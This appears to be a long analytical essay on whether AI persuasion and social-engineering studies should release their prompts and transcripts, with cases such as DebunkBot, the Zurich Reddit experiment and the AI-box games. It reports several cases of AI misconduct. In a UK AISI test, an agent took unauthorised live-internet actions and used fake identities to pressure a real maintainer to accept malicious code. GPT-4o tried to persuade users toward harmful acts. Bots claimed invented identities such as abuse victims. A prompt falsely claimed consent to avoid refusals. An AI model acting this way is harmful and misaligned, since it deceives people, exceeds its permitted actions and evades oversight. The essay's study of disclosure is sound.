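All three studies of written messages published their instructions to the model and protected the people who had supplied information. The software that Czybik and colleagues restricted could do far more of an attacker's work than a prompt could, because it automates the research that makes personalised phishing labour-intensive.

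### Telling developers first

Some tests reveal a weakness in the AI system itself, and researchers can then warn its developer before they publish. Kowal and colleagues, whose test measures how often models attempt persuasion on harmful topics, found that GPT-4o's safeguards were much better at stopping it from helping with harmful acts than from encouraging them. The model refused all 100 requests for direct help with clearly harmful acts, but when the researchers told it to persuade someone else to commit those acts, it tried in 59 cases.

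The researchers, several of whom work at the research organisation FAR.AI, sent an early version of their findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They later tested the June 2025 release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate of attempted persuasion was about 50 percentage points lower than that of earlier versions on two of the most serious subjects, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors. In preliminary tests, two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics.

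In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a shorter account for general readers, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report that Google quickly started work on the problem after hearing from them. That makes it plausible that the warning helped, but doesn't show how much of the drop it caused. The rates had also differed between the March and May 2025 preview versions, and developers change many things between releases. OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved their models for their own reasons.

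After the advance notice, the researchers still published the instructions they gave to the persuading model, the simulated persuadee and the model that judged the conversations. The benchmark's code is also public. This openness is consistent with the weakness they found, which a user could exploit just by asking. However, they temporarily withheld a training procedure that removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals, because it was more powerful than the methods already published. They acknowledge that someone could use the benchmark to train a model to persuade people towards harmful acts, but they don't believe their methods significantly increase what malicious users can do.

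A warning can work here because one company controls the model and can change it for all its users. The researchers can then rerun the test to see whether the change worked. If it did, publishing the old prompt reveals a weakness the new version no longer has. Companies can't make this change to downloaded copies of open models such as Qwen3-32B, which Kowal and colleagues also tested.

Romance scams are harder for a developer to prevent. A developer can train its model to say that it is an AI when someone asks, but it can't train the model to refuse friendly conversation, and a romance scam may consist of little else for weeks. Gressel and colleagues think this is the main reason the filters missed the scam.

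When the weakness is human credulity, there is no single organisation to warn. Researchers could tell email providers, which might block some versions of a message, and large employers, which might change their procedures. Delaying publication is worthwhile only if somebody can use the time to put a specific protection in place, because a delay alone would not make anyone harder to fool.

### A test that reached a real software maintainer

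In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide what to publish about social engineering it had not meant to test. It was measuring how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into simulated computer networks. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*, published in August. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

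In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project. The maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which hosted the project, and later agents in the same test found and used them. If AISI had published its report while this material was still online, human readers could have looked for it too. AISI told GitHub before publishing, and together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted others who were affected and said it would arrange an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

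The public post names the models but not the project or the maintainer. It gives the number of runs and describes the main kinds of behaviour. AISI also admits its own mistakes in the post. It had allowed open internet access without monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, and errors in some of the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the results don't show how often the publicly available versions would behave this way. AISI said it disclosed the incident so that others could learn from it.

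A longer technical report, 35 pages according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives more of the evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably real, though the agent also seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. These passages bear on whether it knowingly deceived real people, on which AISI calls its evidence mixed. They also help to answer commentators who, Pinsent Masons notes, wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the AI developers' new tools.

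### Whether withholding mainly hurts defenders

A common objection to secrecy is that scammers don't need researchers' help. From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from scam operations about AI, and all of them reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers already had scripts to copy and paste, and some managers had begun handing out collections of prompts that had worked. A syndicate that experienced would learn little from a researcher's sample email.

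Defenders, however, need examples. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) analysed a collection of voice-phishing data before developing a system to detect phone scams, and it prints sample lines from the simulated call used to test the system on people. Someone building a similar detector for personalised email would have no access to the raw messages from Francia and colleagues' survey.

Older examples may not be an adequate substitute. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written phishing emails based on public social media data less suspicious than samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which tracks phishing attacks. The more personalised the AI-written emails seemed, the less suspicious people found them (a correlation of −0.49). Different people rated the two sets, but the result suggests that staff who train only on older samples may be unprepared for newer attacks.

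If a published phishing email contains an employee's name, boss and current project, that employee is worse off even if every scammer already has a chatbot. A beginner can get a plausible email from a chatbot but may not be able to build software that researches targets and writes to each of them. Even the syndicates have reasons to want better tools. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficking victims' labour was still cheaper than AI. Free software would save the syndicates the expense of building the system, though they would still have to pay to use a model.

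If attackers can easily produce fake emails, so can defenders. A company can ask a model for a thousand training examples about invented employees without needing a researcher's originals. But it can't generate a reliable record of how real people reacted to each message, so this is the main thing defenders lose when researchers withhold the text. Francia and colleagues provide such a record for the four altered emails in their paper, which is far too few to train a detector. To do this for all 1,436 emails, they would have to check each one for clues to a real workplace, and attackers could then use the ratings to learn which messages people find convincing.

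## Why outside researchers want the materials behind a persuasion claim

To check a claim about an AI system's persuasive power, an outsider would need some of the records that could also help an attacker. The argument for releasing them has four premises: a persuasion figure depends on choices that a short summary leaves out; outsiders can find some errors and alternative explanations only if they have the materials; they use the materials when they get them; and what they find can change the conclusion.

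### What a single figure leaves out

The 2026 UK contest between AI systems and human persuaders shows how much a headline can omit. In the first experiment, elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to roughly match the debaters' reply length and response time.

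The wait was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers dealt with this by giving each model a new limit every day:

new limit = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the target average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the target is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

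| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Unrestricted AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

Two accurate statements of the result are that AI out-persuades coached debaters and that it only ties with them when it writes as much and as fast as they do. A regulator who heard only the first might look for special skill in the AI's arguments, while one who heard the second might consider limiting the length of its messages. The first is the better guide to what an ordinary chatbot could do, because ordinary chatbots don't have to wait a minute and a half before replying. The experiment changed length and speed together, so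 it doesn't show which mattered more. Even a careful summary can lose this kind of detail, as Linch's account of the experiment does by mentioning the word limit but not the delay.

The AI's 6.0-point lead over the uncoached debaters also differs from the study's main estimate of 4.6, because the higher figure comes from those debaters' own experiment and the lower one from a statistical model that pools three experiments. The choice of figure affects how useful coaching appears. Coaching seems to have closed the gap by half a point if 4.1 is subtracted from 4.6, but by nearly two points if it is subtracted from 6.0. The study's direct estimate of the reduction is 1.0 point.

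The choice of opponent and the choice of people to persuade also matter. The AI led ordinary online workers by almost twice as much as it led debaters. Its lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points among those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Across the ten policies, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. A developer who wanted a reassuring figure might get one by picking a policy that most participants already supported.

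A prompt's label can mislead as well. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) asked 12 models to argue emotionally, rationally or with no set style. The emotional prompt produced more emotional language, but it also raised nearly every word-based measure the study used as a sign of rational argument. Readers told only that a prompt was "emotional" would have a poor idea of what the models wrote. The study analysed language and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

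Differences in design may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The choice of language model, the design of the conversation and the subject area together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. This figure should be treated with caution because a statistical model with several factors can fit a handful of studies well by chance, and no factor had a consistently significant effect alone.

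### What outsiders found in the DebunkBot records

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and the model, which became known as DebunkBot, replied to those reasons. Linch reports a 20% reduction in belief that was still present two months later. The researchers published the conversations after removing personal information.

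Pete Brown, Claire Wardle and David Scales then used the transcripts to study how people resisted. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reports that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory. Some treated the bot as a gullible person who believed whatever it read or trusted official sources too readily. Others argued that liberals program all chatbots, or became angry at having to argue with a machine.

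Before-and-after ratings could not have revealed this, because someone who thinks the bot is naive and someone who is bored may both report no change. The distinction matters to anyone trying to improve the bot, because more official evidence is unlikely to persuade a person who distrusts official sources. The transcripts still don't prove what made people resist, since a committed believer might have called the bot naive whatever it wrote.

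The transcripts also showed how the bot tried to persuade people. It produced about 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions. It often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions, affirmation, reflective listening and summaries. Wardle and colleagues find this puzzling because the prompt never named those techniques. It did ask for a conversation that would let people reflect on their beliefs, so the behaviour may be less mysterious than they suggest. Still, nobody could have predicted it with confidence from the prompt alone.

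Costello's team also set up a public website where anyone could try the bot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined the ratings that visitors gave there. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory and 17% were more certain. The individual ratings gave several reasons for caution that an average would have hidden:

- About 6% of visitors started and finished at 0% certainty, so they had no belief for the bot to debunk.
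- Another 3% chose 50% both times. They may have been unsure, or they may never have touched the slider, which started at 50%.
- The most common pair of answers, from 9% of visitors, was 100% before and 100% after. Some of these people may have been joking.

The website's visitors were also unusual. Of those who gave their politics, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and more visitors reported a doctorate than only a high school diploma. The site had no control group, so its results don't show how much of the change the bot caused.

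The website prompted the model to argue against an "epistemically fraught belief", while the original experiment used the term "conspiracy theory". Both prompts are public, so readers can account for this slight difference when they compare the results.

Dollman used individual ratings and message lengths, and left the content of the conversations for later. Dollman got access through a personal connection, after meeting Costello at a panel. Other critics may not get access, particularly if the researchers expect them to be hostile.

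These cases show that outsiders can learn something from the records, but they are weaker evidence that many will try. Wardle and colleagues found no published research, apart from their own, in which people closely read the transcripts of an AI persuasion experiment. They think this is understandable, because such reading takes far longer than running another experiment.

### Reusing Anthropic's arguments

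Other researchers have used software to analyse released persuasion data. In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared human-written arguments with AI-written ones. Linch summarises their result as rough parity between Claude 3 and humans. The Anthropic team released a dataset of 3,939 entries, each containing a claim, an argument for it, and one reader's agreement with the claim before and after reading the argument, on a scale from 1 to 7.

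*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used the dataset to test how well software can predict a reader's final rating from the claim, the argument and the first rating. If most readers barely change their ratings, a program can do well by repeating the first rating, without learning anything about persuasion. Its accuracy is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds what repeating the first rating would achieve.

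Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, looked at the wording of the arguments in this dataset and three others. Their software scores a text on 15 qualities, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, mostly by searching for words and phrases on fixed lists. It converts most counts to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Two matches give a score of 0.63, and eight give 0.98. Anyone can repeat the scoring and trace a result back to particular words.

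Gong and colleagues found that some qualities were associated with persuasion in several datasets, while the effect of others depended on the topic or the side being argued. The software doesn't check whether claims are true, so an invented statistic raises the evidence score as much as a real one. Outside analysts can also mistake chance results for real patterns. Testing 15 qualities in four datasets means making 60 comparisons, and about three would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none of the qualities mattered. Looking for patterns that recur across datasets, as this team did, reduces that risk.

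Researchers who have the arguments themselves can also look for differences in wording that an average effect doesn't show. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a study by Carrasco-Farre found AI-written arguments less readable and more complex than human ones. So even when AI and human writers are equally persuasive, they may persuade in different ways.

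All of this work required the text of the arguments. It did not overturn Anthropic's result, because the later researchers were asking what makes an argument persuasive. Their work comes close to building a simple reward model, the misuse that worries people who want to withhold data. But this dataset is about 7% the size of the one used to train the reward model in the 2025 UK experiments, and it contains single written arguments instead of conversations.

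### Testing why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it makes. When they limited the speed and length of its replies, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. The people it was trying to persuade then gave lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, both by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

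The researchers also tested a rival explanation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had linked an AI system's advantage to language that expresses conviction, especially extreme words such as "completely". In the UK study, the AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead.

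However, the number of claims alone does not explain the published results. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, but this was only about 1.6 more, which implies a rise from about three per conversation to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or did something else well that nobody measured.

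The counting could also be wrong. A program extracted the claims from each message, then searched the web to check them. If it tended to miss claims people phrased casually, it would undercount the debaters' claims and make the gap look larger than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but an outsider could rule it out only by comparing many conversations with the program's list of claims. The claim counts the researchers released would not be enough.

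Deception is even harder to check. A model can mislead people by making false statements or by leaving out facts that matter. A fact-checking program may catch the false statements, but it would not catch the omissions if every sentence were true.

| Check | What an outsider needs | Does it need transcripts? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the effect | Each participant's ratings and assigned group | No |
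| Test another statistical model | The same, plus the issue, the persuader and participants' background answers | No |
| Audit claim counts and fact-checks | Conversations, extracted claims and the verdict on each claim | Yes |
| Look for deception | Conversations and the system prompt | Yes |
| Test a rival account of why persuasion worked | Conversations with outcome labels, or a derived measure that fits the account | Usually |
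| Repeat the study on a new model | System prompt, test statements, survey questions, model settings and the control group's task | No |

An outsider can check whether an effect is real without reading the conversations. Measures derived from the conversations can also help explain the effect, but only in ways the original researchers thought to measure. For example, testing whether flattery persuaded people requires a count of flattering remarks, and if the researchers never made one, someone has to go back to the text.

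Critics can make some useful objections from the published paper alone. For example, Linch objects that small donations are weak evidence about real giving, and more data from the same experiment would not resolve that objection.

### The AI-box experiments

In one well-known series of persuasion tests, the organiser released almost nothing except who won. Some people had proposed keeping a dangerous AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could communicate with its keepers only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied that a sufficiently intelligent system would talk its keepers into letting it out. In 2002, he tested this by playing the AI against two people who were sure they could refuse.

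The players talked for at least two hours in a private text chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, could refuse to let Yudkowsky out for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could lie, but he could not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count as a win. If he failed, he would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first test or $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, let him out. The players could reveal only the outcome unless both agreed to reveal more.

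In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more tests, played for higher stakes after people began offering thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons for the secrecy. One, stated in the rules, is that it spares both players embarrassment. In a July 2002 mailing-list message, he added that readers of a transcript would say they would not have been convinced, and would go on believing they were safe. He also wrote that he didn't want "anyone else to know the human root password". A root password gives full control of a computer, so this was an early form of the worry that publishing a persuasion method would help people misuse it.

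The point about overconfident readers has some merit. A conversation may persuade one person because of what that person cares about, and a stranger who reads it later can easily dismiss it. But the secrecy also prevents readers from ruling out less interesting explanations. A gatekeeper might have released the AI because he came to think that a win for the AI would make people take the danger seriously. He would really have been persuaded, but his decision would be little evidence of whether someone guarding an actual AI would give in.

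Without the records, readers guessed at what had happened. In his essay, Yudkowsky quotes one who suspected that the tests were fake, and others supposed that he had made threats or promised the gatekeeper a fortune. He replied only that there was no clever trick and that he had done it "the hard way". The RationalWiki article *AI-box experiment* objects that keeping the records secret is contrary to the methods of science. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account of a later game between other people, the players promised that the result was genuine. A commenter pointed out that because players can change the rules, those who cite the secrecy rule are choosing to stay silent.

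Readers who believe the players can conclude that one person talked some people into doing something they had been confident they would refuse. That is a useful counterexample to the claim that anyone can simply say no. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They don't provide a reliable success rate, because there were only five gatekeepers and all of them had volunteered. Even in a random sample of five, three wins would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The results also don't show which arguments worked, or what an AI system would have done in Yudkowsky's place.

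Hal Finney, a reader, suggested a way to make the tests more convincing without revealing the method. Before each game, members of the public would question the gatekeeper about why the AI should stay in the box, and the transcript would be public. Readers could then judge how committed the gatekeeper had been, although they still wouldn't know what had changed his mind.

### Repeating the study instead

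One objection to releasing conversations is that outsiders could learn more by running the experiment again. Re-analysis is limited to the original participants and model, and can't undo mistakes in the design. A new experiment uses new people and can test a current model, which matters if the original has been replaced. It also doesn't expose the original participants' conversations.

Some questions can be settled only by a new experiment. Participants in the original DebunkBot experiment were told they would talk to a neutral AI, so they may have trusted it more than they would have trusted a person. Researchers can't tell from those conversations alone what would have happened without that introduction. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports a new study that found little evidence that the conversations were persuasive because the source was an AI. *Just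 the Facts* (2026) concludes that such conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence.

Researchers can also use a different kind of chatbot to test whether the DebunkBot result depends on one design. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a bot that asked people to reflect on the uncertainties in their conspiracy theory, after which they became less convinced of it. This makes it less likely that the DebunkBot result depended on one particular prompt, though it does not show that the two bots worked for the same reason.

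Repeating a study can be cheap. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need roughly 390 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. Paying the people being persuaded £12 an hour for 20 minutes would cost about £3,000. But finding another 56 elite debaters, paying them to prepare and getting them online at the right times would be much harder, so re-analysis may be the only way most outsiders can check the most striking comparison in the 2026 study.

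Researchers replicating a study also need materials from the original team. Wardle and colleagues ask researchers to disclose, at a minimum, their prompts, system instructions, model versions and any rules for processing the output. Without these, a failed replication is hard to interpret because the second team may have tested something else. A successful replication can repeat the original team's mistake. If flattery changed people's minds in the first experiment but the team credited evidence, the same prompt could produce the same flattery and lead to the same wrong explanation.

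Wardle and colleagues worry that because experiments are fast, researchers are tempted to run another one instead of waiting for somebody to read the transcripts. Experiments and reading work better together. For example, their reading of the transcripts suggested that some believers dismissed DebunkBot because they thought it naive about official sources. A new experiment could test this by telling half the participants, before the conversation, how the bot weighs its sources, then comparing how much each half's beliefs change.

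## Personal data and consent as reasons to withhold

Researchers may be unable to share their transcripts even when they want others to read them. The UK AI Security Institute gives personal data as one of its two reasons for keeping most transcripts private. Some results also come from people who never agreed to take part, and removing names from the records doesn't replace their consent.

### Why persuasion conversations are hard to anonymise

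The details that make a persuasion transcript worth studying often identify the speaker, because many of the reasons people give for their opinions come from their own lives. Someone asked whether the state should allow assisted dying may talk about her father's last illness. Someone asked about rents may mention a divorce, and someone asked about immigration may mention a job, a religion or a visa. A good persuader encourages this by asking people why they hold their opinions.

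A single detail may fit thousands of people, but several together can single one out. If N adults live in a town, and unrelated details apply to fractions p₁, p₂ and p₃ of them, then

expected matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

In a hypothetical town of 60,000 adults, 1 in 100 is a teacher, 1 in 100 has a child with epilepsy, and 1 in 20 grew up abroad. The formula gives 60,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.3 matches expected by chance, so anyone who fits all three details is probably the participant. A colleague or former husband would need fewer details to identify the participant.

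Deleting names, addresses and phone numbers stops a search for someone's name from leading to the transcript, and it may be enough for people who said nothing distinctive. But it doesn't hide a participant who said she is a teacher whose child has epilepsy. The AI's replies need editing too, because chatbots often repeat what users tell them. If the survey answers are in a separate file, anyone who can match the two files by participant number also learns the teacher's age, region and politics. An editor could delete her job and her child's illness, but then nobody could study how the AI responded to those details.

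Language models have made this detective work easier. In the secret Reddit experiment that Linch cites, University of Zurich researchers had a model read people's last 100 posts and comments and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the prompt, which included instructions to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and hints about time zones. The prompt shows how much a reader can try to infer about people who post under pseudonyms, though it doesn't show how often the guesses were right, and a guess at someone's age and city doesn't reveal their name.

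Even research on public posts can cause a dispute. A UK team collected posts from a Reddit forum about schizophrenia, anonymised them and published an analysis in 2024. Forum members objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that readers might still be able to identify them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that the paper's later retraction reopened the argument.

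### What participants agreed to share

Researchers write the consent form before they know what the conversations will contain, and its wording limits what they can share afterwards.

| What the form says (invented examples) | What the team could share later |
|---|---|
| Only the research team will read your conversation | Averages and derived measures |
| We may share anonymised conversations with other researchers | Transcripts, with researchers only, if the editing is good enough |
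| We may publish anonymised conversations | Transcripts, with anyone, if the editing is good enough |
| Nothing about sharing | Averages and derived measures; transcripts only after asking again |

A team can ask participants afterwards for wider permission to share their transcripts. Some won't answer, and people who revealed a lot may be the most likely to refuse, so the shared transcripts could misrepresent the experiment. Asking for broad permission at the start avoids this, but people who expect strangers to read the chat may say less, and the test would then measure how well AI persuades people who are being cautious.

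Participants' right to withdraw also limits when and how a team can share their data. The team can delete someone's conversation from its own computers but can't recall it from everyone who has downloaded a public file. If it promises that people can withdraw, it has to wait until the deadline for withdrawing has passed or share the data on terms that let it demand deletion. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an experiment on manipulative AI agents, offers its data only on request, to people who justify their need and sign a usage agreement.

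### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers secretly added AI-written comments to these debates. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed use of AI.

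In their unsigned draft, an extended abstract called *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers report that they selected posts a model could answer without knowing about recent events and randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. The system wrote 16 candidate comments, and a model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers said that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content.

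They commented on 1,061 posts. After discarding those that had since been deleted, they based their results on 478.

| Who wrote the comment | What the writer had to work with | Share that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post and guesses about the poster | 18% (13–25%) |
| Generic AI | The post alone | 17% (12–23%) |
| Community-aligned AI | The post, plus training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
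| Forum users | Whatever they knew | 3% (2–3%) |

This is the source of the widely repeated claim that AI comments did three to six times better than human ones. Profiling the posters was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it added only about one percentage point, well within the range of chance.

*META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of the personas that the AI accounts invented, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The profiling prompt also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, perhaps to stop the model from refusing the task.

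### How the university and Reddit responded

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched, without consulting the committee, from the values-based arguments it had authorised to personalised ones.

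The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the study. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator but took the view that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. The ethics committee added that it had no legal power to prevent publication.

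The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. By 29 April, the researchers had decided not to publish. They also apologised for the discomfort they had caused and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit's demands do not appear to have led to any public ruling by October 2026.

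Ethics committees sometimes allow research without prior consent. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. The researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them opt out of having their data used. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission as well, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission. She thinks the trauma therapist persona would probably have prevented the experiment from qualifying as low-risk, but admits she might not have foreseen it.

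It is debatable whether another method could have answered the question. The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's debates. *I understand your perspective* (2026) also used archived debates from the forum, all written before 2016. But an archive can't show whether a new comment would have changed the poster's mind, because someone who posted years ago can't award it a delta.

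Disclosing the AI would have changed the test too. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) tested AI-written comments under YouTube videos, posted from an account whose profile said it was an AI. Some viewers argued or agreed with the comments, but one replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. A manipulator wouldn't reveal that an AI was writing, so a test that does may understate the danger.

That supports the researchers' case for hiding the AI from the posters, but not for hiding the study from the moderators. The moderators could have kept the secret, though they say they would have refused permission. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* suggested asking the forum's members beforehand whether they would accept this kind of deception for research. Members could then have consented without knowing when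 it was happening. The reader suspected most would have said no.

### What the researchers actually withheld

The researchers closed public access to their draft by 30 April, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and put it online. The draft describes the posting system step by step, and the profiling prompt is public too. Reddit later authorised the moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments. In June 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* and made their dataset public.

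Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession or a history of abuse. All of those claims were false, since an AI wrote them. The original researchers' draft never mentions the invented identities, so someone who read only the draft might attribute the AI's success to better arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with a false identity earned more deltas. They also couldn't tell which model wrote a comment or which of the three kinds it was, because the release doesn't include that information.

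The decision not to publish withheld the full paper, the guesses about individual posters, and the records that link each comment to its type and result. Keeping the guesses private protects people who never agreed to be profiled, but withholding the comment records mainly prevents outsiders from checking the result, since anyone who wants to copy the method already has a good description of it.

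Much in the draft needs checking. The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%, because they had been deleted. If posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, this made the AI look better than it was. Assuming the three groups were about the same size, the remaining 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. This suggests the AI beat the average human comment, but perhaps by much less than the draft claims. The check is rough because deleted posts may have affected the human figure too.

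Another weakness of the comparison with humans is that the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. They randomised which kind of AI comment a post received, but forum users chose which posts to answer. The human figure may also include debates about recent events, which the AI avoided.

Public counts of the AI's activity don't match either. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, about half the draft's overall rate. The accounts may have written follow-up replies that earned few deltas, which would lower the rate, but the public records aren't enough to confirm this. Jaidka and Ahmed's file covers 1,515 threads in five Reddit forums, so some of its comments may not belong to the main experiment.

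### Whether to suppress the results

The moderators argue that publishing would reward the researchers and encourage others to experiment on online communities without permission. They call withholding the paper a reasonable consequence. Academic careers depend heavily on publications, so the prospect of losing one could deter researchers who would risk a formal warning. These researchers had decided that the topic justified breaking the rules, and a milder penalty might not have changed their minds.

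The moderators also object that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals. In comments reported by Retraction Watch, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. People who never received an AI comment can lose that trust too, and letting individual posters withdraw their data would not restore it.

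But suppressing the paper didn't stop its main claim from spreading. News outlets reported the three-to-six-times figure, and people still cite the experiment as evidence of what AI can do outside the laboratory. If the figure is too high, it will keep alarming people without a proper correction. If it is right, platforms and governments have less reason to act on it than if someone had checked it. The forum's users have already been subjected to the experiment, and suppressing the paper leaves the public with only an unreliable result from it.

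The two sides' aims are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Deterrence requires denying the researchers credit, which the university could do while still letting someone else check the records. It could ask an independent statistician to recompute the rates and publish a short report without the researchers' names. The statistician would need to know which kind of comment each post received, whether the comment earned a delta, and which posts the researchers discarded, but would not need the guesses about anyone's age or ethnicity. The moderators might still object that any official use of the data makes the experiment look worthwhile. But researchers hoping to advance their careers would have little reason to repeat it if someone else published the results.

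## Releasing part of the material: redaction, samples and restricted access

A statistician who recomputed the Zurich results and published only the corrected rates would be releasing part of the material. The table compares this option (last row) with seven others.

| Form | What outsiders get | Risk it lowers most | Check it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | Conversations with some passages removed | Exposure of participants, or of a working script | Any that depends on the missing passages |
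| Sample of transcripts | A few whole conversations | Training a persuasion model | Counting how often something happens, if the sample is small or hand-picked |
| Transcripts without outcome labels | The text, but not whose view changed | Training a reward model | Linking the words to their effect |
| Derived measures without text | Numbers computed from the conversations | Exposure, and copying of scripts | Auditing those numbers, or measuring something new |
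| Staged release | The material in instalments | Large harm from one wrong decision | Those that need later instalments, until they arrive |
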